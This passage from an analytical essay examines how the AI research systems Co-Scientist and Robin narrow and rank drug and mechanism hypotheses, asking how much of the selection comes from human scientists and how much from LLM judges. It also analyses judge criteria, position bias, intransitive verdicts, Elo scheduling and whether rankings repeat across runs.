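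People set both thresholds, and the minimum review score strongly affected how many pairs the oncologists could see. A minimum of 5 instead of 4 would have left only 202 pairs across all the cancers, which is another 3.1 bits of selection. A minimum of 3 would have left 8,251, which is 2.2 bits less selection. Moving the minimum by one point on a five-point scale therefore changes the number of pairs about as much as the oncologists' entire choice did. The language model still determined which pairs got a 4.

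The result also depends on whether the choice of leukaemia is counted. Gottweis and colleagues chose it after clinical experts had responded well to the system's proposals across many cancers, and because patients badly need better treatments. Narrowing all 40,696 scored pairs to five drugs takes 13.0 bits, of which people contributed 7.7 by choosing the cancer and the final drugs. Someone who argues that the scientists decided can fairly count from the full set of pairs. However, the people who chose the cancer and the thresholds weren't necessarily the oncologists who chose the drugs, and choosing a disease doesn't determine which drug to try.

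Many of the discards may also have been candidates nobody wanted. Most drugs are poor treatments for most cancers, and 80% of the scored pairs got a 1 or a 2. If no oncologist would have chosen any of those pairs, an average cancer has about 243 serious candidates, and cutting them to thirty takes only 3.0 bits, not much more than the oncologists' 2.6.

### What the laboratory found

The oncologists' five drugs were binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. The first three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while the other two had little or no effect on the cell line for which the paper shows their results. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, did best. It halved the viability of some leukaemia cell lines at just 2 nanomolar, and it took a far higher concentration to do the same to non-leukaemia cells. Using it against leukaemia wasn't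 entirely new, since an earlier trial had found limited benefit in leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease.

Three out of five is encouraging for such a cheap search, but the team didn't report tests of the other 25 drugs on the list or of drugs that the filters had removed. Without those tests, we can't tell which stage was responsible for the result.

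In a second run, the system had neither expert feedback nor the gene scores, and the team asked it for drugs that nobody had proposed for leukaemia and that had no preclinical evidence behind them. Experts tested nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide in the laboratory, and only KIRA6 had much effect. It halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemia control cells, a gap that Gottweis and colleagues consider promising. But two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines.

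One success out of three, after three out of five, is weak evidence of a real difference. If four of the eight drugs were going to work regardless, a random split into groups of five and three would favour the larger group by at least this much half the time.

The second run can't go into a table like the one above because the paper doesn't give the length of the list. The experts' role is also unclear from Gottweis and colleagues' statement that experts "reviewed and selected the top three repurposing candidates". If the experts picked their three favourites from a list of, say, thirty, they did 3.3 bits of selection. If they took the first three on the list, they chose only how many drugs to test, and the ranking determined which ones.

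The team also asked the system for drug combinations and tested seven in two leukaemia cell lines. In one line, five of the seven worked better than expected from the separate drugs' effects, and in the other, three did, including two of those five. Again, the paper reports how many combinations were tested in the laboratory but not how many the system proposed.

### Robin and the choice of mechanism

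FutureHouse's Robin system can start from just the name of a disease. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The software reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on that mechanism. Because there were only ten proposals, an LLM judge could compare all 45 possible pairs.

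The winning proposal was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina takes in and clears debris. Robin adopted it automatically, and a language model then turned it into a short research goal for the next stage, the search for drugs. In Co-Scientist, the scientist writes the research goal.

Robin reviewed about 400 papers and proposed thirty existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis. The judge ranked them using a random 300 of the 435 possible pairwise matches, so each drug had about twenty. According to the preprint, the team then tested the top five.

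| Stage | In | Out | Who or what made the cut | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and laboratory test | 10 | 1 | LLM judge | 3.3 |
| Drugs, first round | 30 | 5 | LLM judge ranked, team set the number | 2.6 |
| Drugs, second round | not stated | 10 | not stated | unknown |

Robin's first round of drugs and the last step of the leukaemia trial both narrowed thirty candidates to five. In the leukaemia trial, oncologists read all thirty and chose five according to their own priorities, whereas the Robin team took the five that the judge had ranked highest. Reporting only that "scientists tested five of thirty candidates" would hide this difference in the human role.

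No human chose the mechanism, though this was the largest decision in the run. It made the largest cut in the table, at 3.3 bits, and that figure understates its effect because Robin then listed drugs only for the winning mechanism. If Robin had also listed drugs for the other nine, there might have been 300 to consider instead of thirty. A biologist who thought inflammation was the better target, for example, could not have pursued it by picking different drugs from the thirty.

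The user can set the number of proposals, which was ten here, and the software prompts the model to generate exactly that many. Asking for twenty would have added one bit to the judge's share without anyone learning more about the disease.

The argument for the human role is that the scientists had plenty of control and could have stepped in. They chose the disease, could read the ranking before going further, and overruled Robin on a practical matter. Robin had suggested measuring phagocytosis with labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because those were available. However, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's own announcement, describes the hypotheses and choices of experiment as Robin's, with people carrying out the physical work. A year later, both teams were stressing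 that a scientist stays in the loop, as Nature Asia reported. Both descriptions fit the run, since people were involved throughout but left the choice of mechanism to the ranking.

### What the team tested, and how many

The preprint lists the first five treatments as exendin-4, fingolimod, MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The strongest was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which is already approved in Japan for glaucoma. Robin's analysis put the increase at 7.5 times the level in control cells, while a human analysis put it at 1.75 times. The tests all used cultured cells, so it isn't known whether ripasudil would help a patient.

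The number of drugs tested is unclear. Five in the first round and ten in the second make fifteen treatments, but the preprint's own list of compounds has 21 entries, or twenty treatments if AICAR and TUDCA count as one. Rodriques and colleagues write that the team tested ten drugs in the first round, which would bring the total to twenty. If so, the first cut was from thirty to ten, or 1.6 bits. It would also matter whether the extra five came next in the ranking or somebody picked them, but neither account includes this.

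One of the five, AICAR with TUDCA, is a combination, although the published prompt for proposing drugs allows only single agents. Either the model did not follow the prompt or someone joined two entries from the list. MFGE8 appears twice, once as a candidate and once as the positive control, a treatment that researchers include because they expect it to work.

When the study came out in *Nature*, FutureHouse added an update to its announcement. The update mentions new tests in primary human cells and highlights another drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm, but it does not change the figure of ten first-round drugs. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a newsletter article about Robin, gives the software's estimate for ripasudil as 1.89 times rather than 7.5, which is much closer to the human analysis. The article may be based on the *Nature* version, since it credits Fordham University,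 which the preprint does not list as an affiliation.

The preprint already listed KL001 among its tested compounds in 2025, but its discussion of results concentrated on Y-27632 and ripasudil. Choosing which tested candidates to write about is another stage of selection, and a reconstruction that ends with the laboratory tests will miss it.

Robin makes its discards easy to inspect. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Robin*, a copy of the software's instructions in an index of open-source projects, each run saves a detailed report on every proposed test and drug, the result of every pairwise comparison, and the final ranking of the drugs. FutureHouse has published complete output folders for ten other diseases and a separate notebook with a full example that uses the paper's settings. A specialist in one of those diseases could read the reports on the low-ranked drugs and judge whether any should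 have ranked higher.

In those examples, the top ten lists for sarcopenia (the loss of muscle with age) and Friedreich's ataxia (a disease of the nervous system) both include SS-31 and elamipretide, which are two names for the same drug. Each list therefore has at most nine different drugs. Anyone counting candidates should merge duplicates first, because removing a second copy of a drug doesn't reduce the scientist's options. Co-Scientist has an agent that helps find duplicates, but the paper doesn't report how many it found.

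### What the missing numbers would change

The most important number missing from the Co-Scientist paper is how many candidates the quick first review discards. Any count of the software's share that starts from the reviewed candidates is therefore a minimum. If the first review discards half of what the system writes, the software's share rises by one bit, and if it discards 90%, by 3.3 bits, which is more than the oncologists' whole contribution in the leukaemia trial. Later checks can also remove candidates, and the paper doesn't give totals for those either.

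Missing numbers can also hide human choices. Before nine cancer specialists rated the 78 proposals mentioned earlier, another oncologist had removed the ones that looked clinically implausible from a longer list. One was pamidronate, a drug that strengthens bone. Patients who take it do better in some studies, but the oncologist judged that this was mainly because they had fewer fractures and other bone complications, not because the drug was acting on the cancer. A filter working from published evidence might well get that kind of judgment wrong.

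The oncologist also removed proposals outside the specialists' expertise, and the final 78 covered only 16 of the 34 cancers. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may partly explain the high ratings, but don't say how many proposals it removed. A reader who saw only the ratings could credit the software with some of the oncologist's work.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because the paper doesn't list the data from the leukaemia, liver fibrosis and antibiotic resistance studies as publicly accessible. Even a complete set of totals would give only the plain count, since the weighted count requires the text of the discarded proposals.

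Totals would still resolve much of the uncertainty, and they are easy to publish. Medical journals already expect systematic reviews to report how many papers were found, how many were excluded at each step, and why. For the leukaemia trial, three more numbers would replace most of the assumptions above: how many leukaemia candidates the system wrote, how many passed the first review, and how many passed both cuts.

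## Finding out whose criteria the ranking applies

Even a complete count of the discarded leukaemia candidates wouldn't explain why they lost. An LLM judge ranks one hypothesis above another by some standard, and if the scientist set that standard, the ranking reflects her judgment. To check whether she did, one can find out who wrote each part of the text given to the judge, then look at how the judge resolves conflicts between the parts.

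### From the scientist's goal to the judge's instructions

Gottweis and colleagues list five default criteria for Co-Scientist: alignment with the scientist's goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Each has a short explanation. For example, a plausible hypothesis has no readily apparent flaws and justifies any conflict with earlier literature. The developers chose these defaults. The scientist's own wishes come in when a model turns her goal into a plan, which can change what she asked for.

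In the ALS example, the scientist asked for a feasible experiment, but the plan doesn't mention an experiment. Feasibility therefore looks like a quality of the hypothesis itself, so a judge could reasonably prefer hypotheses that are easy to study. Novelty appears three times in the plan, as a preference, a criterion and a constraint.

The judge also receives the scientist's original goal, so it may be able to recover what she meant. The changes are small, and a scientist who checks the plan before the run can correct them.

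### What the ranking prompts leave open

Co-Scientist's simpler ranking prompt does not itself define or weight the criteria. If one hypothesis is more novel and the other more feasible, the ranking depends on how the model weighs novelty against feasibility, unless somebody has written a rule in the space for extra notes.

The system uses the debate prompt for candidates near the top. Whatever the scientist asked for, this prompt also tells the simulated experts to consider correctness, practical usefulness, sufficient detail, novelty and "desirability for implementation". The last criterion comes close to asking for the model's own preference about which hypothesis to test.

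The same prompt tells the experts that only one of the two hypotheses can be implemented. This seems to matter in the sample match that Gottweis and colleagues publish, in which the first of two explanations of ALS wins. In the first, a protein gets stuck at the pores of the cell nucleus. In the second, a stress response that most researchers regard as a consequence of the disease triggers it. One simulated expert calls the second idea "undoubtedly more 'outside the box'" and describes it as high-risk and high-reward. But because the experts can choose only one, this expert prefers the "more grounded" first idea, which would also use standard experiments and antibodies already on sale.

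That reasoning makes sense for a laboratory that can run only one experiment. But the leukaemia team tested five drugs, and a scientist who can test five might well want to include a long shot. Here the judge's caution came at least partly from a sentence the scientist didn't write, although a single abbreviated match can't show how often this happens.

### How weights change the winner

Suppose three hypotheses have scores out of 10 for novelty, plausibility and feasibility. A laboratory looking for a new direction might weight these criteria at 50%, 30% and 20%. One with a year of funding left might weight them at 20%, 40% and 40%.

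| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Feasibility | Total, weights 50/30/20 | Total, weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 | **6.8** | 5.4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 9 | 5.2 | **7.2** |

Hypothesis A ranks first with the first weights, and the second weights reverse the whole order, so C ranks first. Both laboratories could have given Co-Scientist the same three words as their criteria.

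Saying which criterion matters most doesn't determine which hypothesis wins either. If plausibility and feasibility share the remaining weight equally, C wins when novelty has less than 27% of the weight, B wins between 27% and 45%, and A wins above that. A scientist who tells the system that novelty matters most could mean 40%, which makes B the winner, or 50%, which makes A the winner. A filter can also determine the winner. Requiring a score of at least 5 on every criterion removes A and C, so B wins without any ranking.

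A ranking can also favor some criteria when nobody seems to have set any weights. *TIGER* (2026), a study of rankers that learn individual researchers' tastes, also used three language models as stand-ins for researchers. Each model gave an idea seven scores from 0 to 100, which were added together. Two of the scores were for novelty, one with access to the literature and one without, so novelty counts for up to 200 of the 700 possible points and feasibility for up to 100.

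### Evidence that the criteria conflict

The weights given to novelty and feasibility matter more when the two conflict, and O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found such a conflict in *Sparks of Science*. They trained two small language models on about 5,500 papers from two leading computer-science conferences, so the models learned from ideas that reviewers had accepted. For 50 problems, an LLM judge then compared the solutions these models proposed with ones from the same models without the training.

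The trained models won 74–86% of the comparisons on feasibility, and the untrained ones won 54–86% on novelty. When the judge chose the better proposal overall, considering both qualities, it picked the trained models' proposals 86–92% of the time. It mostly favored feasibility when the two criteria conflicted, although the paper describes no weights that would make it do so. The same conflict appeared with a second LLM judge.

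A human check gave different results. One of the researchers compared 20 pairs of proposals without knowing which model had written which. For one of the two models, the researcher preferred the trained version on novelty as well, by 95% to 5%, and for the other the two versions were almost even on novelty. One rater and 20 pairs aren't much evidence, but the result suggests that a judge and a scientist can apply different criteria for "novelty". If so, putting the scientist's word in the prompt doesn't ensure that the ranker applies her criterion.

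### How Robin's judge got its instructions

FutureHouse tried to get the criteria from experts' choices. Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug candidates and gave the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the instructions for the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The instructions ask for the drug most likely to succeed both in the experiment and eventually as a therapy. They put existing evidence first, followed by the clarity of the mechanism, safety, feasibility and finally novelty. The judge should not prefer a novel drug if that means giving up strong evidence for a safer, more established one. This is much more guidance about trade-offs than Co-Scientist's prompts contain, and it seems to preserve a good deal of what the experts wanted. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, while random picks from thirty would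 match about 3.3. (The paper doesn't say whether this test used comparisons that Gemini had already seen.)

The experts' reasons are harder to preserve. Suppose an expert prefers a drug with clinical data to one that has only worked in cells. She may trust the evidence more, worry about side effects, or know the first drug better. All three reasons lead to the same choice, so Gemini would have to guess which one to write down. The paper mentions the results of the comparisons but no written explanations. A single list of priorities also hides any disagreement between the experts, and it can't include an exception that an expert would make only on seeing a particular drug. Some of the choices were probably close to random, since experts who saw the same pair twice picked the same drug only 61% of the time.

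Robin's published list for glaucoma shows what these priorities can lead to. Netarsudil and ripasudil, ranked first and third, are already approved glaucoma drugs. The prompt that generates the candidates includes an instruction to balance novelty with evidence, but a judge that puts evidence first will tend to favour the candidates with the longest record. That may be right for a doctor who wants something that works, but it doesn't help a researcher looking for a new treatment.

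The experts compared drugs, so their preferences don't explain why Robin chose to work on phagocytosis. A separate prompt governed that choice, with instructions for the judge to prefer laboratory tests that are biologically relevant, simple, quick to read and easy to run in a standard laboratory. Ghareeb and colleagues don't describe any expert comparisons behind that prompt. Choosing the test also settled the mechanism, so a cause of blindness that takes months to reproduce in cultured cells would have been at a disadvantage even if it mattered more to patients. The largest decision in the run therefore depended partly on laboratory convenience, under criteria that presumably came from FutureHouse's developers.

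### Rankers that learn from citations

Some researchers write no criteria and instead train a ranker on what other scientists have valued. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, formed 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right for 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in its training data.

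The criterion here is a paper's expected number of citations, which comes from everybody who cited those papers. Tong and colleagues defend this with the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Such a standard should at least be less idiosyncratic than one person's. But people cite papers for many reasons, and the researchers who cited these weren't choosing what to study next. In one example, the model correctly predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will get more citations than one on generating training data, partly because data methods go out of date faster. That is a reasonable forecast of attention, but it has little to do with whether either paper's idea is correct. By this standard, a correct hypothesis about a rare disease could rank below a doubtful one about a common disease.

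The training data also differ from the hypotheses a scientist has to choose between. Abstracts usually report results, which an untested hypothesis doesn't have yet. Ideas that failed and never led to a paper don't appear in the data.

GPT-5.4, a general model without this special training, scored 81.6% on the same test. So an ordinary LLM judge may already be good at predicting what tends to get cited, and if it is prompted to judge "impact", it could apply much the same standard. This may depend on the model. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) asked a much smaller model to sort papers into bands by citation impact, and before training, the model put most of them in the high band. After training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the real bands, where 1 would be a perfect match.

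A ranker can also learn from one person. *TIGER* had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas and trained a separate ranker on each researcher's ratings. It then compared each ranker with rankers trained on someone else's ratings, to test whether it had learned that researcher's preferences or only a general idea of quality. When all the ratings come from one person, it is clear whose criteria the ranker is meant to apply, though that person doesn't have to state them.

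### Criteria that affect what gets written

In Co-Scientist, the judge's preferences also influence later candidates, and the summary of recurring criticisms can add new criteria. For example, the sample summary for ALS advises that, when in doubt, ideas should "err on the side of testability in a reasonable timeframe and budget". It also suggests that reviewers may look more favourably on ideas with a clear path to a therapy. The sample goals, as published, ask for an explanation of the disease and mention neither a budget nor a therapy. A model wrote this advice from reviews that a model had also written, and later agents receive it as part of their instructions.

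Some of the system's other prompts also have built-in preferences. One method of improving a winning hypothesis is to request a version that emphasises "simplicity and practicality". Another is to request out-of-the-box ideas, which should have the opposite effect. The Supervisor agent tracks how effective each method is and uses those statistics to decide which agents to run. If it measures effectiveness by tournament results, which the paper doesn't specify, methods that suit the judge's criteria will also get more computing time.

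A simple model shows how quickly a small preference can grow. Suppose a system writes 100 hypotheses, half cautious and half bold, and the scientist would find the two kinds equally good on average. The judge's scores are normally distributed, but every cautious hypothesis gets a bonus of half a standard deviation, so a cautious hypothesis beats a bold one 64% of the time. The top five then become the parents of the next 100, and each new hypothesis is the same kind as its parent.

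| Set of 100 | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 74 | 26 |
| Third | 90 | 10 |
| Fourth | 96 | 4 |

Across all four sets, the system writes about 90 bold hypotheses. With a judge that had no preference, it would have written about 200, so even a complete log is missing about 110. Co-Scientist should drift more slowly, since it keeps the original candidates and still adds some that don't descend from winners. DeBardeleben compares the general problem to genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions and can settle on one type too early if selection removes the alternatives before the program explores them.

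Robin's prompts restrict the candidates more directly. The prompt for proposing laboratory tests specifies simple, quick ones, so a slow test may never reach the judge. The prompt for drugs specifies commercially available compounds, which rules out any molecule that somebody would have to make first. One way to look for such missing candidates is to run the system again with the same goal but a different criterion and see whether new kinds of hypothesis appear.

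### Can the scientist read and change the criteria?

Written criteria have an advantage over a scientist's taste because other people can read and edit them. Anyone who thinks Robin's judge gives novelty too little weight can see that the prompt lists it last, move it to the top and rank the same drugs again. A senior scientist's feeling about which project will work is much harder to examine and change. She may not be able to explain it, and her colleagues may never find out that she has been rejecting a certain kind of project for years. In this respect, an LLM judge with a published prompt could give scientists more control over their criteria than they had before.

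DeBardeleben argues that every ranking rule needs an owner within the institution and a record of how it changes. Following the physicist Alvin Weinberg, he treats the choice of which good science to support as a question of values, and a ranking rule puts somebody's answer to that question into software. For Robin's choice of mechanism, the owner would be a named person who could explain why a quick test should count for so much, and a biologist could ask that person to change the rule.

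Editing a criterion in the prompt helps only if the model applies it. One check is to change a single line of the prompt and rank the same candidates again. If moving novelty from last place to first barely changes the top ten, either the candidates hardly differ in novelty or the model is mostly using criteria that aren't in the prompt. Rankers trained on citations or ratings are harder to correct because their criteria are in the model's parameters. Tong and colleagues' model writes out its reasoning, which a scientist can read and disagree with, but she would probably have to retrain it on different examples to change the criteria it has learned.

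## Checking whether the ranking repeats

Reranking the same candidates under an edited prompt shows the effect of the edit only if the ranking would otherwise have stayed the same. It may not have, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If half of a shortlist changes between runs when nobody has changed anything, chance picked part of that list.

### The rerun test

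Researchers can run the test by repeating only the tournament, using the same candidates and reviews as in a finished run, and counting how many hypotheses from the original short list are still on the new one. Keeping the candidates fixed matters most for a system like Co-Scientist, which uses tournament results to write new hypotheses. A complete rerun would produce different hypotheses, so the two lists would be hard to compare.

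A tester can change the random seed, the order in which the prompt presents the two candidates, the judge model or the wording of the prompt. It is best to change one at a time, starting with the seed to see how much the list varies by chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of LLM judges, recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance, repeating each one unchanged, and reporting the differences between setups alongside the differences between repeats. If a new seed replaces two of five candidates and a reworded prompt also replaces two, the wording probably had little effect.

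The number of survivors should also be compared with the number expected by chance. Two unrelated lists of $k$ candidates from a field of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, which is 0.8 for lists of five from thirty. Three survivors out of five would therefore be much better than chance, but luck would still have filled the other two places in the laboratory. That may do little harm to the science if the candidates that swapped places were about equally good, but neither the scientist nor the ranker's criteria would have chosen between them.

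### How much luck a tournament contains

Ghareeb and colleagues report that Robin's tournament had 300 random matches among 30 drugs, an average of 20 per drug.

Suppose drug A would win 60% of its matches in the long run and drug B would win 50%. The standard error of the difference between their results over 20 matches each, treating every match as independent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

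The true difference between A and B is 0.10, or about 0.64 standard errors, so A finishes behind B about a quarter of the time. Running more matches reduces how often this happens, but slowly.

| Matches per drug | Total matches for 30 drugs | Chance that A finishes behind B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 33% |
| 20 | 300 | 26% |
| 50 | 750 | 16% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 8% |

Treating the matches as independent somewhat overstates the role of luck. When Robin's judge saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, so much of a drug's record depends on which opponents it happens to meet. If each drug meets 20 of the other 29 and 12% of choices would change on a repeat, A finishes behind B about 18% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the Bradley-Terry model also adjusts for the strength of each drug's opponents. Comparing all 435 pairs, instead of 300, would remove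 the chance involved in which opponents a drug meets and reduce the figure to about 6%. Ghareeb and colleagues capped the number of matches to save time and computing, but the other 135 would have made the ranking noticeably more repeatable.

Luck matters most at the cut-off. Robin's team tested the top five drugs, so it made no difference whether a drug came first or third, but a drug that came sixth instead of fifth didn't get tested. Even if the 30 drugs' win rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, neighbours in the ranking would be only 3.4 percentage points apart. With 20 independent matches each, the sixth-best drug would then finish ahead of the fifth-best about 38% of the time. A rerun would keep roughly three or four of the five, almost always including the best two.

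Robin's choice of mechanism is more vulnerable to inconsistent judging, because only first place counted and each of the ten proposals had just nine matches. If the judge was as consistent with mechanisms as it was with drugs, a proposal that deserved one more win than its closest rival would still finish behind that rival nearly a fifth of the time. Robin would then have based its drug search on a different mechanism.

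Repeating each match and taking the majority verdict would reduce this kind of luck. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to LLM judges 50 times each and found that most verdicts were stable but a substantial minority were not. It estimates that on a benchmark of 100 questions, judging each question once gives about 14 wrong outcomes, while taking the majority of 11 trials gives about five. For Robin's drugs, 11 trials per pair would mean 3,300 comparisons instead of 300.

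### Why steady leaderboards are weak evidence

Most research on whether LLM judges give repeatable results concerns leaderboards of language models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran the same judge ten times on a leaderboard of ten models. With the main judge, a version of Gemini, the same models took first place and made the top three and top five in every run, although two closely matched models in the middle swapped places in four of the ten runs. Three other judges, all versions of Claude, also kept the same model in first place, but their top three or top five varied between runs.

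However, a leaderboard averages over many questions, so the errors tend to cancel out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* used a judge to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same judge on those answers again. The overall score moved by about one percentage point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A match between two hypotheses is more like a single prompt than a whole leaderboard, and a drug's rank in Robin depends on about 20 such matches.

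### A different judge

Replacing the judge model usually changes the ranking more than replacing the seed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judge models from three companies decide 4,000 chatbot contests that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, the best judge ordered about two differently from the voters, the median judge about six, and the worst about fifteen.

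Judges of research ideas seem to agree somewhat better than that range suggests. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) ranked eight systems that generate research ideas, using one judge from Google and another from OpenAI. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81 and the same winner. A second comparison tested different language models inside one idea-generating system. The correlation was 0.83, but each judge put a model from its own company first. This is only one case, but it is consistent with judges favouring ideas from their own family of models.

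In Co-Scientist, Gemini judges the candidates and also writes nearly all of them, so a bias of this kind would mostly cancel out, but not for a hypothesis the scientist wrote herself.

Gottweis and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two Gemini models each compare Co-Scientist's answers to 15 research goals with answers from three ordinary language models. All four judges ranked Co-Scientist's answers first, which is decent evidence that its lead doesn't depend on a Gemini judge. But the judges compared whole systems rather than the candidates within a run, so the result doesn't show whether an OpenAI judge would have given the oncologists the same thirty drugs.

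### Which candidate comes first in the prompt

Gottweis and colleagues measured the simple prompt's bias towards the second candidate by judging 2,000 matches in both orders. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The direction of the bias varies between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions.

If the system assigns positions at random, the bias doesn't favour any particular kind of hypothesis, but it adds luck. Suppose that, between two equally good candidates, the one in second place wins 60% of the time. A candidate that is second in 14 of its 20 matches then has an expected win rate of 54% instead of 50%. That 4-point gain is larger than the 3.4-point gap between neighbours in the evenly spread field. In a field of thirty, one or two candidates would be second in 14 or more of their matches, and about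 as many would be second in six or fewer.

A fixed rule about positions would be worse. If the newer candidate always came second, for instance, the bias would favour newer candidates in every run, and a rerun with a new seed would repeat the error. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal the bias but require twice as many matches.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Sometimes no ranking fits all the verdicts, because the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chance can produce such a cycle, but so can a consistent judge that always picks the hypothesis that is better on two of three criteria, just as the three-person committee did. Repeating the matches won't remove a cycle of the second kind, since the judge will give the same three verdicts again.

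Elo ratings work badly when results form a cycle. In *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2025) proved that when results don't fit a single scale of strength, the ratings players settle towards depend on who plays whom. They illustrated this with three players of rock-paper-scissors. Each plays a different favourite move 90% of the time, and a coin decides any draw. The paper player then beats the rock player 86% of the time, the rock player beats the scissors player equally often, and so does the scissors player against the paper player, so no player is better than the others overall.

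In one simulation, 80% of the games were between rock and paper, and in another, 80% were between rock and scissors. Solving their equation for the first schedule puts paper about 236 points above rock, with scissors halfway between them. The second schedule puts rock about 236 points above scissors. The rock player therefore moves from last to first, although nobody's play has changed.

Gottweis and colleagues cite this paper when they acknowledge Elo's limitations, but they argue that Elo is still a good proxy for relative ranking. Whether they are right depends partly on how often the judge produces cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using answers to everyday instructions from three language models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when there were clear gaps in quality between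 all three models, and on 8.5% when the models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% of instructions however close the models were, which is not much better than the 25% that coin flips would give.

Both judges are old, and newer ones may well do better. But if Robin's judge produced cycles at GPT-4-Turbo's rates, its 300 matches would contain roughly 50 to 110 of them. Most would probably involve drugs far from the cut-off, where they do little harm. Robin saves every comparison, so anyone can count the actual cycles. *CurmElo*, a method for ranking things by people's choices, scores each item by how many of these contradictions it is involved in. A high score for the drug in fifth place would be a reason to look at the sixth and seventh as well.

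Better prompts don't seem to reduce cycles much. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six, with limited success. Xu and colleagues had more success changing how the tournament was run. Position bias contributed to the cycles, so they had each pair judged in both orders. They also compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Cycles remain, but the ranking no longer depends on which pairs happened to meet. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead combines several judges and gives less weight to comparisons on which a judge seems unreliable.

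### Early losses and the match schedule

Robin picks its pairs at random, so every drug gets about the same number of comparisons. Co-Scientist compares new and top-ranked candidates more often, and if there are cycles, this schedule can affect the ratings in the way Hamilton and colleagues describe. They add that ratings may never settle when a system chooses pairs according to the current ratings, as Co-Scientist does.

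The schedule can distort the ranking even without cycles. A good candidate that would win 60% of its matches against typical opponents rated 1200 has a 6% chance of losing its first three. With the chess value $K = 32$, which may not be the value Co-Scientist uses, those losses take its rating from 1200 to about 1154. It would then need about eleven more matches, on average, to get back to 1200. But it would no longer be new or near the top, so it might wait a long time for those matches.

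By contrast, if a mediocre hypothesis wins its first three matches by luck, the system gives it more matches against strong opponents and it will probably drop back. The schedule therefore corrects undeserved success better than undeserved failure. The scientist sees a list with few obviously weak hypotheses and no sign of the good ones that lost early.

There is a reasonable case for scheduling matches this way, since thousands of comparisons cost money and most candidates near the bottom presumably belong there. Xu and colleagues themselves propose choosing opponents by current rating, because a new entrant can then be placed after far fewer comparisons. To check how much this scheduling loses in Co-Scientist, one could reset a random sample of low-ranked candidates to a rating of 1200 and give each twenty new matches. If hardly any reach the short list, the early losses mostly ranked them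 correctly.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Robin's judge did well in the one consistency test that Ghareeb and colleagues report. It repeated its choices 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the human experts and 50% for coin flips. On average, its top ten shared 7.25 drugs with the experts' top ten. That overlap is also hard to attribute to chance, since two random lists would share seven or more drugs only about once in 200 tries.

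So replacing the judge with a human expert might make Robin's short list less repeatable. If every pair were equally hard, a 61% repeat rate would mean that an expert makes her usual choice about 73% of the time, compared with about 94% for the judge. Even a judge that always picked each expert's usual choice would then match her individual choices at most about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the experts therefore probably comes from the experts' inconsistency.

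However, a judge can be consistent and still be useless. One that always chose the drug whose name came first in the alphabet would repeat its choice 100% of the time, have no position bias or cycles, and produce the same short list on every rerun. The 88% figure could also include some position bias, because a judge that favours the second drug it sees will repeat its choice if the same two drugs are shown in the same order. Ghareeb and colleagues don't mention swapping the order.

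The experts' 61% isn't necessarily a failing either. If two drugs are about equally promising, it's reasonable to choose one today and the other next week. The experts may also have been tired, or have noticed something new on the second reading. A judge that always picks the same one of two similarly promising drugs is more repeatable but has no better reason for its choice.

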